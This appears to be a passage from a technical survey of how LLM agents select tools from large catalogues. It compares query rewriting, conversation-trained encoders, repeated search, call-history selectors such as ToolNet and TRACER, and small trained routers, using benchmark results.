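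A rewrite can also drop something the user said several turns ago, such as a price limit. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Lupart, Mekonnen and colleagues, 2026) describes the second-placed system, which for this reason used the rewrite only to find candidates. GPT-4.1 then reordered the top 20 with the full conversation in view. Reordering raised nDCG at 1 from 51.2 to 53.3 on a scale of 0 to 100 and left nDCG at 5 unchanged. An agent with a shortlist of tools needs no separate reordering step, because the model that reads the shortlist already has the conversation in its context. The rewritten query only has to get the right tool onto the shortlist.

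The quality of the rewriter matters a great deal. On QReCC, BGE-large reached 49.7% with a small rewriting model, compared with 69.1% when the last three exchanges were simply added to the question. GPT-4-Turbo's rewrites were much better but took about 1.3 seconds each, while BGE-large needed 18 milliseconds to encode a question with three exchanges.

The best evidence on rewriting for tools comes from *MagicSelector*, a project by the phone maker Honor. It generated dialogues between users and a phone assistant with 237 tools, and measured completeness at 10.

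| Method | Completeness at 10 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 54.9% |
| The same search after GPT-5 splits and rewrites the request | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B with a general reranker | 83.4% |
| Embedding model trained by Honor | 87.7% |
| Trained embedding model and trained reranker | 95.7% |
| Both, with a trained rewriter | 96.0% |

GPT-5's rewriting added 23.5 points, but not all of that gain came from using the history, because the test includes single-turn requests and GPT-5 also split requests for several things into parts. ToolQP, a small model from *Beyond Single-Shot* (2026) that breaks a request into sub-tasks and searches for each in turn, reached 79.0%, about the same as GPT-5. An ordinary reranker did better than either, without any rewriting. Once Honor had trained both the embedding model and the reranker on this kind of data, rewriting added only 0.3 points. Half of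 the test set uses tools from areas that the training data did not cover, so the trained models had not simply memorised the catalogue. However, Honor generated the dialogues itself, and real users' requests are likely to be less tidy.

### Training the encoder on conversations

Yang and colleagues trained an embedding model to do the rewriter's work internally. Their ContextualRetriever, built on GritLM, reads the whole conversation but forms its vector only from the tokens of the last message. If the conversation has $N$ tokens, the last message has $m$ of them and $\mathbf{r}_j$ is the model's output at token $j$, then

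$$\mathbf{q} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=N-m+1}^{N} \mathbf{r}_j$$

Each output also depends on the tokens before it. In the running example, the output at "it" can therefore reflect the order, while the average excludes the long text about the email.

The model is trained on three tasks together. It learns to place a question near the right passage and away from wrong ones, as in Shi and colleagues' training for tools. It also learns to place the question near the vector of a GPT-4-Turbo rewrite of it, and it continues to predict the next reply so that it keeps its language ability. The training conversations start at random points, so their histories vary in length.

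On TopiOCQA, ContextualRetriever ranked a correct passage in the top 20 for 81.7% of questions, compared with 47.7% for GritLM given the whole conversation and 69.5% for GritLM given GPT-4-Turbo's rewrites. It took about 80 milliseconds per question, compared with about 1.1 seconds for GritLM when it wrote its own rewrite first. On QReCC, which was not part of the training data, ContextualRetriever reached 82.7%, hardly more than the 82.4% of ChatRetriever, an earlier model trained on conversations.

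Yang and colleagues also counted how often a search returned passages that answered an earlier question instead of the current one. GritLM did this most and ContextualRetriever least, at every point in the conversation. A tool selector with this kind of training should be less likely to retrieve `find_order`, but it would need many conversations labelled with the right tool at each step. Yang and colleagues had 45,450 training questions, while Zhang had 90 labelled AppWorld requests for training COLT.

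### Searching again at every step

The remaining option is to search again after every step, as MCP-Zero and BRIA do. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a single search on 1,228 web tools from ten domains, such as travel, finance and music. Some of its tasks need several independent calls. Each of these tasks has a simple version that states the requirements outright and a hard version that only hints at them, for example by asking for "hotels with good record" instead of asking to sort hotels by review score. In the sequential tasks, each call needs the result of the one before.

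With a single search, the agent works with the tools that match the original request. With repeated search, ToolBench's retriever runs again before each round of reasoning. In a third setting, the agent gets every tool from the task's domain, about 120 on average. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent called exactly the required tools.

| Model and tools offered | Independent calls, simple | Independent calls, hard | Sequential calls |
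|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4, one search | 88.6 | 3.1 | 81.7 |
| Claude 4, search at each step | 93.3 | 47.2 | 84.9 |
| Claude 4, all tools in the domain | 89.2 | 46.3 | 82.7 |
| Claude 3.7, one search | 76.2 | 9.3 | 60.9 |
| Claude 3.7, search at each step | 81.4 | 29.6 | 65.1 |
| Claude 3.7, all tools in the domain | 73.5 | 18.6 | 61.5 |

Repeated search did better in every case. On the hard tasks, Claude 4 went from almost never choosing the right set of tools to choosing it almost half the time, on a strict measure that counts one missing or extra tool as a failure. Final answers also improved, with Claude 4's rate of correct answers on the hard tasks rising from 13.9% to 43.8%.

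Repeated search helped mainly with vaguely worded requests. On the hard requests, a single search over the domain's tools returned only 57.8% of the required tools, compared with 94.5% on the simple ones. Once the agent has reasoned about what the user wants, the conversation contains plainer words to search with. Repeated search added just 3.2 points for Claude 4 on sequential calls, even though the agent learns what it needs for those only from earlier results. The sequential requests have no hard version, and Claude 4 scored 81.7% on them with one search, which means that the search nearly always found the tools.

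Part of the gain may come simply from seeing more tools. Each search returns 20 tools by default, so an agent that searches at every step can see many more in total than one that searches once. A fairer comparison would give the single search a longer list. When Mazhar and colleagues did this on their retail tasks, MCP-Zero's repeated searches beat the single search with only one of the two models.

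## Predicting the next tool from earlier calls

Methods that rewrite the request, train the encoder or search again at every step all compare a text about the current need with a text about each tool. A selector can also use the order in which agents called the tools on earlier tasks. For example, after an agent has looked up an order for a customer who wants to cancel it, the next call is nearly always `cancel_order`, however the customer worded the request. The selector can therefore predict the next tool from the previous calls, much as a language model predicts the next word from the previous words.

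Jia and Li (2025) measured how well an agent's earlier tool calls predict its next one in *AutoTool*. (A December 2025 paper uses the same name for a different system.) Their agent carried out simulated science experiments and made 6,014 tool calls in 322 runs. They expressed uncertainty about the next call as entropy, $-\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$, where $p(t)$ is the probability of tool $t$. Without knowledge of earlier calls, the entropy was 3.50 bits, equivalent to a choice among about 11 equally likely tools. Knowing the last call reduced it to 2.52 bits, or about six tools, and knowing the last two reduced it to 1.93 bits, or about four. After `go_to`, the agent called `look_around` 88.7% of the time.

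The last of these drops, the 0.59 bits from adding the second-to-last call, is probably too large. Many pairs of calls occurred only a few times in the data, and when a pair occurs only twice, the tool that follows it can look perfectly predictable by chance. A rough correction for small counts removes about 0.47 of the 0.59 bits, but only 0.04 of the 0.98 bits from the last call.

### Counting which tool follows which

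Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *ToolNet*, built a selector from such counts. The weight of the step from tool $i$ to tool $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of times } j \text{ came directly after } i}{\text{number of calls to } i}$$

If past runs contain 100 calls to `find_order`, and 60 of them were followed by `cancel_order` and 25 by `send_email`, ToolNet gives those two tools weights of 0.60 and 0.25. After a call to `find_order`, ToolNet shows the agent only the tools that have followed it, each with its weight as a preference score. ToolNet uses vector search for the first call, which has no predecessor. The weights can also change over time. A language model scores every call in a finished run from −3 to 3, so a tool that stops working loses weight and a substitute gains it.

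With gpt-3.5-turbo on 1,000 ToolBench questions and 3,992 tools, ToolNet's answers passed 69% of the time. An ordinary agent with eight retrieved tools at each step passed 61% and used more tokens. On API-Bank, ToolNet scored 75% and the ordinary agent 70%. When Liu and colleagues left the preference weights out of the prompt, ToolNet's score on API-Bank fell to 70%, so the gain there came from the weights rather than from the shorter list.

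ToolNet assumes that few tools ever follow a given tool. In its statistics, about 80% of ToolBench's tools had fewer than six different successors, which is consistent with this assumption but may largely reflect how few runs there were. In two of ToolBench's three parts, over 90% of the tools received fewer than six calls in total, and a tool called five times can't have more than five successors.

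A list that is too short can leave out the right tool. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* tested ToolNet with nine open models on the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. All nine did worse with ToolNet, by 12.1 points on average. On ToolSandbox, a set of phone-assistant tasks with 34 tools, the average loss was 1.9 points. In five of the failures with one model, the tool the agent needed was missing from the list, and the agent gave up or answered without it. Catalogues this small fit in the context, so ToolNet could offer little benefit there.

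Jia and Li's AutoTool uses the counts to avoid calling the language model at all. It looks up the last two calls in past sequences and gives each possible next tool the score

$$0.5 \times \text{frequency} + 0.5 \times \text{similarity}$$

where the similarity compares the agent's latest reasoning with the tool's description. If the best score is above 0.1, AutoTool tries to fill in the tool's arguments from earlier results. If it can fill all of them, it runs the tool directly, and otherwise the language model decides as usual. Direct calls can make up at most 30% of all actions, and two can't come in a row.

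AutoTool saved 15% to 25% of model calls. On the science tasks, the share of sub-goals the agent reached fell only from 71.6% to 70.8%. On simulated household tasks it rose from 39.4% to 53.1%, but that version also had a rule that listed the available tools after repeated failures. Another agent scored slightly lower on the same tasks when it used AutoTool without the rule, so the rule probably explains the gain. Skipping the model is riskier with a tool like `cancel_order`, where an unnecessary call cancels someone's order, than with `look_around`, where it wastes a step.

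### Adding the request

Counts alone don't reflect what the user wants. *Dynamic Tool Dependency Retrieval for Lightweight Function Calling* (Patel, Belli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that writes to several people and looks up one email address after another. The counts then make a second address lookup seem likely after the first, which misleads an agent that has only one recipient.

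DTDR uses both the request and the earlier calls, and has two versions. The clustering version groups past requests by similarity and keeps separate transition counts for each group. The selector assigns a new request to the nearest group and looks up which tools followed the same sequence of calls there. The linear version joins the request and the names of the earlier calls into one text, embeds it, and trains a single layer of weights to predict the next tool. Each embedding has 384 entries, so the layer has only about 6,500 weights for a catalogue of 17 tools.

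The table shows how often each selector ranked an acceptable next tool first on TinyAgent, a set of office tasks with 17 tools. The agent plans the whole sequence of calls before it runs any of them, so it sees no results while planning.

| Selector | Input | Plans of 2 calls | Plans of 5 calls | Plans of 9 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, as in ToolNet | Last call | 44.6% | 53.7% | 50.6% |
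| Trained classifier | Request | 50.0% | 21.7% | 12.9% |
| DTDR, clustering | Request and earlier calls | 88.6% | 60.3% | 49.7% |
| DTDR, linear | Request and earlier calls | 96.3% | 88.5% | 85.1% |

The classifier that uses only the request predicts the same tool at every step, so it does worse as the plan gets longer. The clustering version does well on short plans, but few past runs match a long sequence exactly. The linear version still gives a useful ranking for sequences that are not in its data. Most of the benefit of using history comes from the last three calls.

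Whether the shortlist helps the agent depends on the model. The three smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, chose more accurately with the linear version's shortlist than with the full list on all four of Patel and colleagues' test sets. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and GPT-4o improved only on TinyAgent. On the other three sets they lost between 2.5 and 10.9 points, because the shortlist sometimes left out a correct tool that they would have picked from the full list.

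TinyAgent has nearly 40,000 plans, while each of the other sets has fewer than 5,000. The linear version's accuracy kept rising up to about 10,000 examples and dropped sharply below 1,000, so having too few examples probably explains part of these losses. Both versions also fail on tools missing from the training data. Patel and colleagues suggest passing the full tool list to the model whenever the selector's confidence is low.

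### Storing the conversation with each transition

DTDR still describes a situation only by the request and a list of tool names. *Experience-Evolving Multi-Turn Tool-Use Agent with Hybrid Episodic-Procedural Memory* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds short summaries of the conversations in which past agents went from one tool to the next. Its system, H-EPM, gives the agent a tool for summarising its current situation. If the agent uses it, H-EPM compares the new summary with the stored ones and suggests the two tools whose summaries match best. Otherwise it suggests the two tools with the highest weights. The weights favour transitions from short successful runs, so lookups that only lengthen a run get lower weights. The agent can still call any tool.

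TRACER, by Kher and colleagues at Microsoft, uses stored conversations to decide which tools the model sees at all. It prepares its records from past successful runs:

1. It cuts each run into user turns and arranges the sequences of calls as a tree. The root is the start of a turn, every other point in the tree is a sequence of calls, and its branches are the tools that came next.
2. For each branch, it stores the share of past turns that took it and the average embedding of the conversations in which they did.

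Then, at each step of a new task:

3. It finds the point that matches the calls made so far in the current turn. If the tree has no such point, or the point has no branches, TRACER ranks the whole catalogue by vector search instead.
4. It embeds the current conversation, without the tool calls, and computes its cosine with the stored vector of each branch. It sets negative values to zero and divides by the total, so the contextual scores add up to 1.
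5. It combines the logarithm of the contextual score, $L$, with the logarithm of the transition frequency, $P$:

$$s = \frac{(1-w)\,L + w\,P}{T}$$

6. It converts the scores into probabilities. If the highest is below 0.20, the records do not favour any tool clearly enough, and TRACER uses vector search here too.
7. Otherwise it passes the k highest-scoring tools to the language model, which chooses among them.

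TRACER recomputes the weight $w$ and the temperature $T$ at every step with a 12-parameter model. The model's inputs are the gap between the two most frequent branches, the highest contextual similarity, the number of past turns behind the most similar branch, the length of the request and the number of earlier turns. The temperature changes how spread out the probabilities are in step 6 but doesn't affect the ranking.

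### An example with two candidates

In the running example, the assistant has found the order and emailed the receipt, and the user types "now cancel it". This starts a new turn, so TRACER is at the root of the tree. Suppose that only two tools have ever started a turn. In past runs, 70% of turns began with `find_order` and 30% with `cancel_order`. The conversations in which an agent cancelled straight away usually had an order in them already, so the current one resembles them more, with a cosine of 0.52 against 0.28. Divided by their total of 0.80, these become contextual scores of 0.65 and 0.35. With $T = 1$ and natural logarithms, the scores are:

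| Candidate | Transition frequency | Contextual score | $s$ at $w = 0.02$ | $s$ at $w = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `find_order` | 0.70 | 0.35 | −1.04 | −0.70 |
| `cancel_order` | 0.30 | 0.65 | −0.45 | −0.82 |

With $w = 0.02$, the ranking depends mostly on the conversation and `cancel_order` comes first. Raising $w$ gives more weight to the habit of looking up the order first, and above $w \approx 0.42$, including at $w = 0.5$, the lookup ranks first. The 0.20 threshold has no effect with two candidates, because the higher probability is always at least 0.5. The highest probability can fall below 0.20 only with six or more candidates.

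In Kher and colleagues' main test, the average learned $w$ was 0.019, so the transition frequencies had almost no influence on the ranking. The tree helps mainly by limiting the candidates to tools that have followed the same calls before.

### Results when every earlier call is correct

The main test combines customer service in retail and telecom, with 128 tools and 7,128 steps. Under teacher forcing, GPT-5.4 chose as follows.

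| Tools shown to GPT-5.4 | Selection accuracy | Prompt tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 57.2% | 14,170 |
| 5 from TRACER | 61.9% | 2,810 |
| 5 from TRACER with equal weights for $L$ and $P$ | 50.5% | 2,790 |
| 5 from vector search with the conversation as query | 27.7% | 2,910 |

The vector search embeds the same conversation as TRACER but compares it with tool descriptions. A conversation about a late parcel resembles other conversations about late parcels far more than it resembles any tool's documentation. The tree also narrows the candidates, so the stored conversations don't account for all of the 34-point difference. A separate test on API-Bank, which has just 131 steps, kept the tree and replaced only the stored conversations with tool descriptions, and GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell by 21 points. The learned weight also matters, since TRACER with equal weights did worse than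 the full list.

TRACER cuts the prompt by 80%, but it may not cut the cost by as much. At GPT-5.6 Luna's prices, a fully cached prompt of 14,170 tokens costs as much as about 1,400 new tokens, and a tool list that changes at every step can break the cache. Kher and colleagues counted tokens but did not measure cost.

TRACER beat the full tool list in 21 of 24 pairs, formed from six test environments and four models, when the best version and shortlist length were chosen for each pair. The basic version won 19. The pairs are not independent, because three of the six environments are different sizes of the same retail and telecom test.

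Much of the gain comes from requests that need a specialised tool. In 315 steps, the right call was one of five narrow tools, such as `add_gift_message` or `split_order_shipment`. GPT-5.4 called the generic `get_order_details` instead in 36.4% of these steps with the full list and 16.4% with TRACER. Looking up an order before changing it is harmless, and many agents would do so, but under the test's instructions the models didn't need to. Some of these "wrong" picks would therefore only have delayed a real customer.

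Other errors would do harm. When a customer asked only for a return label, GPT-5.4 with the full list of tools tried to return the items. With TRACER, which did not show it the return tool, the model chose `get_return_label`.

### When the agent leaves the recorded paths

GPT-5.4's gains largely disappear in free running, and its low accuracy at steps with no match in the tree helps explain why. With ten tools shown under teacher forcing, GPT-5.4 was right at 59.0% of all steps but at only about 16% of the unmatched ones, which implies about 65% for the matched ones. Unmatched steps make up 12.7% of steps under teacher forcing and 36.7% in free running. If both accuracy rates held in free running, overall accuracy would be about 47%, ten points below its accuracy with the full list.

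This is only an estimate, because Kher and colleagues did not score individual steps in free running. The equal task success suggests that GPT-5.4 recovers from many of the misses. GPT-5.4-mini left the tree about as often but kept its gains, because it has more trouble with the full list and so benefits more from a shortlist. The records come only from runs that succeeded, so they contain few examples of how to continue after a mistake.

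Kher and colleagues propose showing the full list of tools whenever a step has no match in the tree. They estimate that this would raise accuracy at those steps by 38 points on average and keep 84% of the token saving. They have not tried it in free running, where such steps are about three times as common and the saving would be smaller.

Requiring an exact match for the whole turn may make the problem worse than necessary. In a test with Grok-4 on the 128 tools, matching only the last two calls left 9.6% of steps outside the tree instead of 12.4%, and accuracy was 1.5 to 2.9 points higher. Accuracy varied by about four points between parts of the data, so it is safest to conclude only that matching two calls did as well as matching the full sequence. Patel and colleagues likewise found little benefit beyond three calls. A trained router that reads the history as text doesn't need an exact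 match.

### New catalogues and general-purpose tools

A new catalogue has no past runs, so TRACER has to rely at every step on vector search, which was the weakest method in its own test. When a tool is added to an old catalogue, agents can find it only when TRACER falls back to vector search, until they have used it successfully. Nobody has measured how many runs a tree needs to become useful.

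The data in the main test may also make the method look better than it is. Only 636 of its 2,791 turns are original recordings. The rest are synthetic or adapted, and Kher and colleagues generated new sequences from a graph of which tools occur together. If the test sequences follow the same patterns as the training sequences, the next call is easier to predict than it would be with real customers. But with every model, TRACER also beat the full list on API-Bank and on the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks, neither of which has synthetic sequences.

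In the banking test, two general tools for searching documents account for half of all calls. An agent may need them at any point, so earlier calls are little help in predicting when. The tasks are also long, with about 40 calls each, and 43.4% of steps had no match in the tree. The basic version of TRACER did worse than the full list with all four models, by 16 points with Grok-4 when TRACER showed ten tools.

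Adding three general tools to every shortlist recovered 5.8 points for GPT-5.4 but left it 2.2 points below its result with the full list. TRACER picks these tools automatically, choosing those whose calls are spread most widely over the tree. In the retail and telecom test, the same addition lowered accuracy by 1.0 point because the general tools only distracted the model.

Even in banking, the records helped with rules about order. An agent must unlock a sensitive tool before using it, and no successful run opened an account without this step, so the tree offers the account tool only after the unlocking step. GPT-5.4 made the unlocking call 24.6% of the time with TRACER and the general tools, compared with 14.8% with the full list. But its accuracy at steps that read customer data fell from 72.1% to 38.6%.

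### Suggesting the right tool is not always enough

*Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* did not include TRACER, but it examined whether a similar memory, H-EPM, helps because of its suggestions. H-EPM produced a statistically reliable gain in only four of 18 combinations of model and benchmark, and it needed 2.7 times as many model calls on ToolSandbox. The next test changed only H-EPM's suggestions. Scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

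| Agent on ToolSandbox | Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.5 | 57.9 | 58.8 |
| H-EPM | 60.3 | 62.0 | 55.4 |
| H-EPM, random suggestions | 57.1 | 66.3 | 55.3 |
| H-EPM, no suggestions | 60.2 | 63.3 | 59.8 |
| No memory, told to try its tools before giving up | 59.4 | 64.5 | 62.1 |
| H-EPM, always the correct next tool | 68.2 | 64.3 | 66.6 |

Most of the gain remained when the suggestions were random or removed, and a single instruction in the prompt did about as well. Agents that went from failure to success with H-EPM made about twice as many tool calls, so the benefit seems to come from trying more, which the memory leads agents to do regardless of what it suggests.

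Correct suggestions helped, but many tasks still failed. Of 138 such failures, only six came from choosing the wrong tool. In 81, the agent made a call it shouldn't have or left out one it needed, and in 44 it supplied the wrong arguments. When asked how long it was until Christmas, an agent with H-EPM looked up the current date but guessed the wrong year for the holiday, and answered 622 days instead of 108. H-EPM's links record which tool came next, but not that the year has to come from the earlier result.

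ToolSandbox has only 34 tools, so these results provide little evidence about catalogues where finding the tool is the main difficulty. They do suggest that it helps to keep more from past runs than the order of calls. The same experiments also tested turning H-EPM's summaries into short written advice, such as to fetch the current date before calculating with it. The advice produced reliable gains in nine of the 18 combinations and a reliable loss in one, with almost no extra model calls.

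## Small trained routers against large general models

A trained router is a language model that has learned from many conversations which tool came next. It reads a new conversation as text, so it doesn't have to find the current sequence of calls in a record of past runs. Training takes more effort than prompting a general model, so it is worthwhile only if the router chooses better, or about as well for less time and money. Yao and colleagues make the strongest claim that it does. They report that agents completed more tasks with their ACE-Router, which has 8 billion parameters, than with any of the much larger general models tested as selectors.

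### How ACE-Router learns to choose

Existing collections of tool conversations cover far fewer tools than MCP offers, so Yao and colleagues generated their own:

1. They collected 627 MCP tools from two benchmarks, MCP-Universe and LiveMCPBench.
2. They embedded every definition and linked any two tools whose cosine similarity was above 0.82.
3. They repeatedly picked a tool at random and had a language model write a variant of it. A variant might add features, take different inputs, do the step before or after, or apply the same idea elsewhere. For example, `get_user`, which looks up one person, became `query_users`, which filters and sorts many. Each variant received a link to its original, and the catalogue grew to 2,005 tools.
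4. They walked at random along the links to gather small sets of related tools.
5. For each set, GPT-4o wrote a task and a rough plan, then played the user, the assistant and the tools in a conversation of several turns. No real tool ran.
6. At every tool call in a conversation, they took the called tool as the right answer and the conversation up to that point as the query and history. This produced 15,092 training examples.
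7. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these examples.

The fine-tuning is light because it uses LoRA, a method that leaves the model's weights alone and learns a small correction to each weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Yao and colleagues used a rank of 8, so $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, training adjusts about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Experts also chose tools for 100 of the simulated conversations, and their choices agreed almost perfectly with GPT-4o's (Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is full agreement). So the labels are sound, although real users may well talk differently from simulated ones.

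### Results against general models

The table shows task success in per cent on the same test that Yao and colleagues used for the embedding models, again with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent.

| Selector | MCP-Universe | MCP-Mark |
|---|---|---|
| No router, Gemini 2.5 Pro picks its own tools | 41.80 | 40 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 46.14 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 47.41 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.25 | 44 |
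| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.98 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.79 | 46 |
| ACE-Router | 53.44 | 60 |

Part of the improvement does not come from training. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when a separate call chose the tool than when it chose the tool itself, even when that call went to the untrained Qwen3-8B. The MCP-Universe percentages are consistent with 713 scored items, of which the agent got 298 right without a router, 329 with the untrained router and 381 with ACE-Router.

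The trained router's lead over the best general model is smaller than its gain over the untrained Qwen3-8B. On MCP-Universe it leads the general model by 26 items, including seven each in repository management and financial analysis, six in 3D design and one among the 334 location items. On MCP-Mark it probably leads by six tasks, completing 30 of 50 while the general model completes 24. If the results were independent, chance would produce a gap of six tasks or more in roughly one comparison out of four. The gain over the untrained Qwen3-8B, 52 items on MCP-Universe and nine tasks on MCP-Mark, is much harder to attribute to chance.

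Yao and colleagues then made the choice harder by adding tools. This barely affected any router's performance on MCP-Universe, but on MCP-Mark the general models' performance fell much more than ACE-Router's.

| Selector on MCP-Mark | Tools of the task's own server | Tools of all servers | With generated variants | With LiveMCPBench tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No router | 40 | 32 | 26 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 42 | 38 | 32 | 30 |
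| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46 | 40 | 36 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48 | 40 | 44 | 36 |
| ACE-Router | 60 | 56 | 54 | 56 |

With the LiveMCPBench tools added, ACE-Router's lead over the best general model grew to ten tasks. But both kinds of added tools come from the catalogue it trained on, since LiveMCPBench supplied part of the original 627 and the variants came from the same generation process. The router had learned to distinguish these tools during training, whereas the general models had not seen them before. A fairer test of resistance to noise would add tools from a source not used in the router's training.

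### History and variants work together

To find out what produced the gain, Yao and colleagues retrained the router without the history, without the generated variants, and without both. Arranged by what each version kept, the results look like this (MCP-Universe first, then MCP-Mark):

| | Original 627 tools | With generated variants |
|---|---|---|
| Query only | 46.70 / 42 | 48 / 52 |
| Query and history | 47.12 / 44 | 53.44 / 60 |

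The plain fine-tuning in the top left corner barely improved on the untrained model, which scored 46.14 on MCP-Universe and 42 on MCP-Mark. Adding the history to plain fine-tuning gained only 0.4 points on MCP-Universe and one task on MCP-Mark, but it gained about five points and four tasks once the training data included the variants. The usual summary of this work, that a router gains by reading the conversation, omits that the gain was large only after the model had trained on tools that closely resemble one another.

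One possible reason is that with 627 tools, the model can learn which tool usually goes with which kind of request and has little need for the history. When the list contains near-duplicates, the earlier steps may be the only way to choose between them. The experiment cannot distinguish this from the simpler explanation that more tools produce more varied conversations, and varied data generally help fine-tuning.

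### Familiar tools, generated agents and older rivals

ACE-Router was trained on conversations about MCP-Universe's tools, though not on its tasks. Its results on MCP-Universe are therefore a fair guide for a company training a router on a catalogue it already has, but they show little about how the router would handle tools written after training. None of the training tools came from MCP-Mark, but it also covers GitHub and browser automation, so some overlap is likely.

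The same doubt applies to the results on agents. Yao and colleagues collected descriptions of more than 40 agents, generated variants of them, and simulated conversations to make 156 test cases. ACE-Router, without any training on agents, chose the right one in 91.6% of cases, more than any general model in the comparison. In one case the user has asked for a code review and then an analysis of trading sentiment, and now wants a financial forecast with policy recommendations. The right agent is `economy_forecasting_agent`, whose description includes "forecast economic trends and guide policy recommendations". GPT-4o-style simulation starts from the descriptions, so requests repeat their wording far more often than real users would. The result shows that the skill carries over from tools to agents within the same kind of generated data.

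ACE-Router is also limited in how many tools it can consider. It reads the definition of every candidate it receives, so it is a form of full-list selection by a different model. Its training examples could hold at most 32,768 tokens, which is room for about 150 tools at Arcade's average of 213 tokens per definition, before any history is added. A catalogue of thousands would still need a vector search first. Yao and colleagues suggest that the method could scale to all the tools on the web, but their tests do not support this.

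The comparison used general models from 2024 and 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated it with models from 2026. Newer models may gain less from a router, just as Claude Opus 4.5 gained less from Anthropic's tool search than Claude Opus 4 did.

### A small router in front of three agents

The closest thing to an update is *Beyond Plain MCP* (November 2026), which put a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter router in front of three agents built on open models. An embedding search picked 30 candidate tools, and the router gave the agent those that scored above a threshold, 2.6 on average. The agents attempted 119 tasks, built from 21 templates, in a simulated company with 42 tools. Each agent also ran in "code mode", where it searches for tools itself and writes a short script that calls them. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

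| Agent | Full list | Router | Code mode | Router and code mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7 | 82.4 | 99.2 | 98.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6 | 86.6 | 89.1 | 93.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 36.1 | 56.3 | 55.5 | 67.2 |

The router clearly helped only the weakest agent. It cut tokens per task by 38% to 52% for all three agents, but for Qwen and Gemma it did not raise the study's main measure (success minus penalties for tokens and waiting time) by more than chance could explain. In front of code mode, it made no reliable difference, even after a second batch of 119 tasks. The study is too small to rule out modest gains for Gemma and Nemotron, whose results moved in the same direction in both batches.

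The router was accurate, leaving out a needed tool in only 3 of the 119 tasks, but the strong agents already had little trouble choosing among 42 tools. A router can help more with a larger catalogue, though there the embedding search that runs before it limits how well it can do. It also matters how the system handles a missing tool. In one early version, an agent that lacked a tool could keep asking for more, and with 2,000 tools this made the router setup 14 times slower.

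### Learning to pick the exact set

In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (2026), Zhou, Magesh and colleagues at Meta trained a router that selects tools without processing the whole catalogue. The router splits the request into steps, BM25 finds up to 15 candidates for each step, and the router picks one tool per step.

A larger model, Llama-4-Maverick, wrote example plans and choices with the right answers in view, and the small models learned to imitate them. Reinforcement learning followed, in which a model tries out its own plans and choices and learns from a score. For a choice, the score is 1 if the tool is right and 0 otherwise. For a plan with $n$ steps and $N$ required tools, it combines

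$$\text{precision} = \frac{n_{\text{cov}}}{n}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n_{\text{cov}}} \frac{1}{\rho_i}$$

Here $n_{\text{cov}}$ is the number of steps whose search finds a required tool that no earlier step has found, and $\rho_i$ is that tool's rank. Suppose a user wants a flight and a hotel, and the model plans three steps, for the flight, the hotel and the weather. If the flight tool ranks first and the hotel tool second, precision is 2/3 and recall is (1 + ½)/2, or 0.75. The score is their harmonic mean, 0.71, and nobody has to judge the plans by hand to compute it. The unneeded weather step lowers precision, and a vaguely worded hotel step lowers recall.

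The test used 2,124 ToolBench requests and counted only exactly right sets of tools.

| Model and method | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick (402 billion parameters), own workflow | 10.1% |
| Llama-4-Maverick, best of four prompted methods | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained by imitation only | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained by imitation and reinforcement | 41.5% |

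Even the smallest trained model beat the large one. Zhou, Magesh and colleagues also report that the trained models work on other tool collections, and with embedding search in place of BM25, without further training. This is plausible because the model reads only one step and a few tool definitions at each choice, so it learns to match texts rather than memorise a catalogue.

The comparison favours the trained models. From 21,361 training requests, they learned how many tools ToolBench usually lists and which of several similar tools it usually includes, and the strict measure rewards both. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* found that fine-tuned search models owe part of their lead to this kind of knowledge. Llama-4-Maverick, a 2025 model, had only a few examples in its prompt.

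The more serious limit is that the test leaves out prerequisites such as a login or an order lookup, which are the tools selectors most often miss when a request needs several calls. Zhou, Magesh and colleagues kept a required tool in the training and test data only if the user's words point to it.

### Routers that choose among agents

Cheng, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGate*, trained models of 3 to 7 billion parameters to route requests to agents for services such as food delivery and flight booking. The router first decides whether to call one agent, plan a sequence of several, answer directly, or stop because the request is unsafe. It then chooses the agent and fills in the arguments. It can therefore decline a request, unlike a selector that always returns a candidate. They trained on 2,400 requests and tested on 400 others.

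| Method | Right action | Right agent | Exact arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity and word matching | 92.5% | 92.3% | 86.0% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary tool calls | 24.0% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| AgentGate with Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| AgentGate with Phi-3.5-mini | 96.3% | 93.0% | 86.0% |
| AgentGate with Mistral-7B | 65.0% | 24.3% | 35.0% |

Similarity matching chose the agent as well as the best trained model did, and better than the rest. The trained Qwen2.5-7B filled in arguments better and caught every unsafe request, while similarity matching caught 80%.

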